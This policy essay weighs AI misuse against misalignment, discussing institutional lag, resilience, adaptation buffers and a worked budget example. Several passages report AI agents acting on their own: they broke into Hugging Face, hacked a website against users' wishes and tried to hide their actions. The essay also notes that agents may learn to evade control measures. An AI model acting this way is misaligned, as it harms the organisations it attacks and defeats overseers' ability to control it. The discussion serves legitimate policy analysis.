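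Despite this resemblance, AI misuse could overwhelm existing institutions if there is much more of it. A police force that copes with three burglaries a year would be overwhelmed by 3,000. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, applies this worry to biology, arguing that AI could make a catastrophe possible without acting by itself, just by reducing the skill needed to design and make a pathogen. The reply also claims that leading models already give meaningful help, but the best evidence doesn't establish this. The laboratory trial of novices found no clear benefit, though it used models from mid-2025. The resemblance is therefore fairly safe to rely on for fraud and most hacking, but not for biology.

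### When the government is the misuser

Shlegeris distinguishes between weak actors who gain destructive power and powerful actors who gain control. Police forces and intelligence agencies may not restrain the powerful actors, because they may work for them. For example, a president who uses AI to watch every opponent could order these agencies to help.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how the Chinese government has used face recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing to persecute the Uyghur population of Xinjiang. In this case the police were misusing AI themselves, so the harm did not come from their adapting too slowly.

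Democracies face milder versions of the problem. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that the Pentagon asked for access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes", potentially including autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance. Domestic surveillance was one of the main sticking points over restricting such uses, according to an interview in Persuasion with the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball notes that the American government can't normally wiretap its citizens without a warrant. That rule limits what officials may collect, but probably does less to limit what AI can infer from records they already hold.

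Existing institutions have a poor record on misuse by states, as Biopreparat and NSA's silence about EternalBlue showed. In democracies, one branch of government did sometimes correct another, as when American judges ruled against the encryption export controls and Congress limited NSA's role in civilian computer security. But those corrections depended on independent courts and legislators, and the encryption rules lasted about two decades.

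Richard Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that most of the worst biological weapons probably came from militaries, and that focusing on militaries rather than terrorists can reverse the right policy. People who mainly fear terrorists will want to keep strong models off the open internet, while those who mainly fear foreign militaries, which will have such models anyway, might want to release them so that defenders can use them too. A government that wants to address misuse therefore has to decide which of these threats it is trying to reduce.

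### The case for resilience

History partly supports the claim that institutions will adapt in time. Officials eventually acted in every case, and the worst fears mostly did not come true. No known epidemic came out of a gene-splicing laboratory, strong encryption did not blind the intelligence agencies, nobody is known to have released a virus built from mail-order DNA, and decades of hacking have killed few people.

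Narayanan and Kapoor attribute such outcomes to resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. On the early internet, worms that spread by themselves did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, testing their software automatically and repairing it faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. A hospital that can restore its files from backups overnight is resilient whether a gang, a government or a misaligned AI system locked them.

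Their May 2026 essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping a company from selling a model. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

- it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated;
- it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm;
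- it relies on unilateral power, such as an emergency declaration, instead of the normal process of government.

A president who banned a model by decree because a terrorist might one day use it would be doing all three.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a technology in few hands. Even for nuclear weapons, which need scarce uranium, nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and AI has no equivalent material. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep advanced AI in few hands, a government would have to license models and restrict the ones that anyone can download. These restrictions could also fail all at once, for example if someone found a much cheaper way to train a model.

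Lawmakers responding to an attack can propose overly broad restrictions. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

They accept some milder measures, such as testing models before release so that defenders have time to prepare. Anderljung and Hazell would go further and limit a model's abilities when other measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. A filter that blocks instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen seems to meet those conditions. A ban on models that write persuasive emails would not, because it would block far more legitimate sales emails than fraudulent ones.

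The resilience view gives good reason to think that ordinary defences can absorb much AI misuse. It gives less reason to think that security institutions will adapt in time, because software companies and volunteers did most of the adapting to internet worms. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that government help might have reduced the damage. They call American policy on resilience "underwhelming" and blame decades of accumulated procedures and veto points.

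Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also doubt that adaptation will happen without deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths on British roads have fallen partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people became more careful. The paper sorts adaptation measures by when they take effect. For example, a weapons maker worried about fraudulent emails could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and put a few misleading documents on its servers to make stolen files less useful.

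By September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had written in AI as Normal Technology that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think events support their view overall, because the misbehaving agents were discovered while they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

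### Why quiet years prove little

If few people could have carried out an attack, its absence is weak evidence of how well institutions guard against it. Mail-order DNA is the clearest example. Almost every supplier in the MIT-linked test sent the DNA, so screening can't be the main reason nobody has attacked this way. The attackers' incompetence also prevented more harm than any official did in the cases of Aum Shinrikyo's helicopters and the bomb at Leipzig/Halle.

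By giving unskilled people patient, expert guidance, AI may remove the protection that comes from their lack of skill. But thousands of virologists have long had dangerous skills and almost none have used them to kill, which suggests that fewer people want to kill this way than are able to.

The lack of attacks so far is reassuring only while few people are able to carry one out. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. Among 10,000 people with the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, so decades without an attack are no surprise. If AI gave the skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100. This calculation assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to release a virus, and that AI could replace laboratory experience. The second assumption is more doubtful.

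The time available to adapt matters as much as the number of attackers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers", which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the technology from spreading. A buffer is the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and when it becomes widely accessible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast notes, *Helen Toner*.

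If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the gap between the best models and public ones, a buffer lasts months, while the median lag to a dedicated rule or body in the five cases was eight years. The cost of training provides a longer buffer, but perhaps not long enough. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later a company claimed it could match the model for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for $100,000 in eight years. This projection is weak because it relies on one company's claim, and it covers the cost of matching an old model, not the newest one.

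Some responses can be completed within a buffer of months, such as the repair of the DNA-screening software and Anthropic's closing of the spies' accounts. In both cases, companies were fixing their own products. But the American government was 15 months late in replacing its framework for DNA screening.

### Misalignment's partial owners

The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that no institution was ready for misalignment. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) notes that Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it. Detectives are trained to look for a suspect, but it was OpenAI that had to discover that its own software had carried out the attack. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a Georgetown University research centre,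 calls the episode evidence of "a huge blind spot in AI policy".

The claim that loss of control has no owner is still too strong, since the European AI Office and California already have some legal power over it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. That could quickly give the problem an owner, since companies already have the engineers and the logs, and liability would give them a stronger reason to use both.

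Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that misalignment is an incoherent idea, which would leave little for any institution to take responsibility for. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Its two writers have spent their careers on environmental controversies and claim no special knowledge of AI. They object that people call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it ignores what its users wanted and hacks a website to find an answer. The complaint about loose usage is fair, but it has less force if misalignment means only acting against the intentions of both developer and user, because the bioweapon is then misuse and the hacking is misalignment.

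The writers also argue that worry about misalignment has drawn attention away from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI. They point out that every high-profile incident involved models in training or testing, not released products with reasonable safeguards. That is some comfort to ordinary customers, but the agents broke into organisations that were not part of any test.

Ngo's objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that misuse and misalignment should be handled separately at all. He proposes to treat both as the work of "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. He argues that defenders usually don't need to know whether a person or an AI is in charge. Monitoring an AI's behaviour takes much the same equipment as monitoring its users, and a model that turns against its developer at a chosen moment poses a similar technical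 problem to a model in which somebody has planted a secret trigger.

Relying on existing institutions works well for detection. If Ngo is right, a bank that improves its monitoring is already handling part of the misalignment problem. It works less well for response. Police can arrest a hacker, but an agent that nobody instructed has to be shut down or retrained, and usually only its developer can do that.

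It is unclear how hard the developers' part will be. The Korea Times attributes the recent incidents mostly to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor say that known methods of AI control, meaning limits placed outside the model, such as cutting off its internet access, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they don't consider control a solved problem, because agents will get better at evading it.

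### Who owns a risk, and how much of it is left

Whether extra effort should go to misuse or misalignment depends on how much harm from each would remain after everyone else has done their part, and how much of that harm the effort could remove. So even if existing institutions are responsible for misuse and none is responsible for misalignment, it doesn't follow that the extra effort should go to misalignment.

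In this invented example, misuse and misalignment would each do 10 units of damage a year over the next ten years, or 100 in total, if nobody acted. An institution is responsible for misuse, and its defences stop 90 per cent of the damage once they are in place. No institution is responsible for misalignment, but AI companies stop 20 per cent of the damage from the start for their own reasons, so 80 units remain.

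The damage left from misuse depends on the owner's lag. With a two-year lag, 20 units get through before the defences start and 1 unit a year gets through for the remaining eight years, for a total of 28. In general, the damage left is 10 + 9 × the lag in years, up to a maximum of 100. Suppose someone has a fixed budget to spend on either problem.

| Owner's lag on misuse | Damage left: misuse / misalignment | Share of the remainder that the budget removes: misuse / misalignment | Units removed: misuse / misalignment | Better use of the budget |
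|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28 / 80 | 5% / 5% | 1.4 / 4.0 | Misalignment |
| 8 years | 82 / 80 | 5% / 5% | 4.1 / 4.0 | About equal |
| 12 years (longer than the time available) | 100 / 80 | 5% / 5% | 5.0 / 4.0 | Misuse |
| 2 years | 28 / 80 | 10% / 2% | 2.8 / 1.6 | Misuse |
| 12 years | 100 / 80 | 2% / 10% | 2.0 / 8.0 | Misalignment |

The argument for prioritizing misalignment fits the top row. When the lag is 12 years, an institution with staff, money and legal power is still responsible for misuse, yet more of that problem remains unsolved than of misalignment, which no institution is responsible for. The last two rows change only how easily money solves each problem, and the ranking reverses again.

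The ranking reverses at a lag of about 7.8 years. This is close to the median lag of the five cases only because of the numbers assumed. If companies stopped half of the misalignment damage instead of a fifth, the ranking would reverse at about 4.4 years.

Slow institutions leave AI misuse more neglected than its long list of responsible agencies suggests, which is a reason to move some effort towards it. But the damage left from misalignment stays at 80 units whatever the lag. Evidence that police and regulators are slow is therefore a reason to worry more in total. It doesn't show that misalignment is better handled than people thought, though critics of the argument can easily draw that lesson.

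A third use for the budget would be to put the defences in place sooner, perhaps by paying people to draft a screening standard or test a regulator's software. Under the formula, if the lag is eight years, getting them in place a year sooner saves 9 units, more than twice what either direct use saves. If the lag is 12 years, a one-year gain saves nothing, because the defences still arrive too late.

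A problem can have institutions responsible for it and still get almost no effort. Several agencies now have a part in the rules for benchtop DNA synthesisers, for example, but Sentinel Bio knew of nobody working full-time on the machines' security.

Nobody has measured the shares the example assumes, and its most generous assumption is that the two risks are equal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves priority if it would be large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude, and that there is no record of similar events to check them against. If misalignment were a tenth as dangerous as misuse, only 8 units of it would be left, and the two-year lag in the top row would already favour prioritising misuse.

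Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, is more pessimistic and considers the state a poor steward of both misuse and misalignment. In the example, that would mean a long lag for misuse and little hope that a government will ever take on misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of American policy partly supports him. In May 2026 they could find no concrete federal action even on measures that all sides of the AI debate favoured, such as auditing, though the guidance on control incidents and the new rules on DNA orders have come out since. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. *Radical Optionality* assumes that a dual-use technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight. If so, the state can't realistically be kept out, and Tabarrok's complaint is a reason to improve how it governs AI.

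### What only developers or only states can do

Comparative advantage is also a weaker reason to prioritise misalignment than it first seems, because Anderljung and Hazell list several defences against misuse that police can't build. A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, filter the model's outputs, check who its customers are, and keep records that let police with a warrant trace a piece of text to its source. It can also test for dangerous abilities before release, when outsiders have access only if the developer grants it.

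Only states can punish offenders, impose sanctions and restrict exports. Much of the export control system for chemical weapons limits access to dangerous chemicals and their ingredients, and does little to restrict knowledge of how poisonous they are. That approach would still work even if every criminal had an AI chemist. States can also make agreements with one another. Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese members of a long-running dialogue on whether the two governments could coordinate against AI misuse by groups such as terrorists.

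AI developers' defences against misuse work only while the developers control access to the model. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that capable models no longer need to run in large data centres. Once someone has a copy on their own computer, the developer can't see their requests or ensure that the model refuses harmful ones. Preventing misuse then depends on the companies that sell DNA, chemicals and laboratory equipment, and on the governments that decide whether those companies must check their customers.
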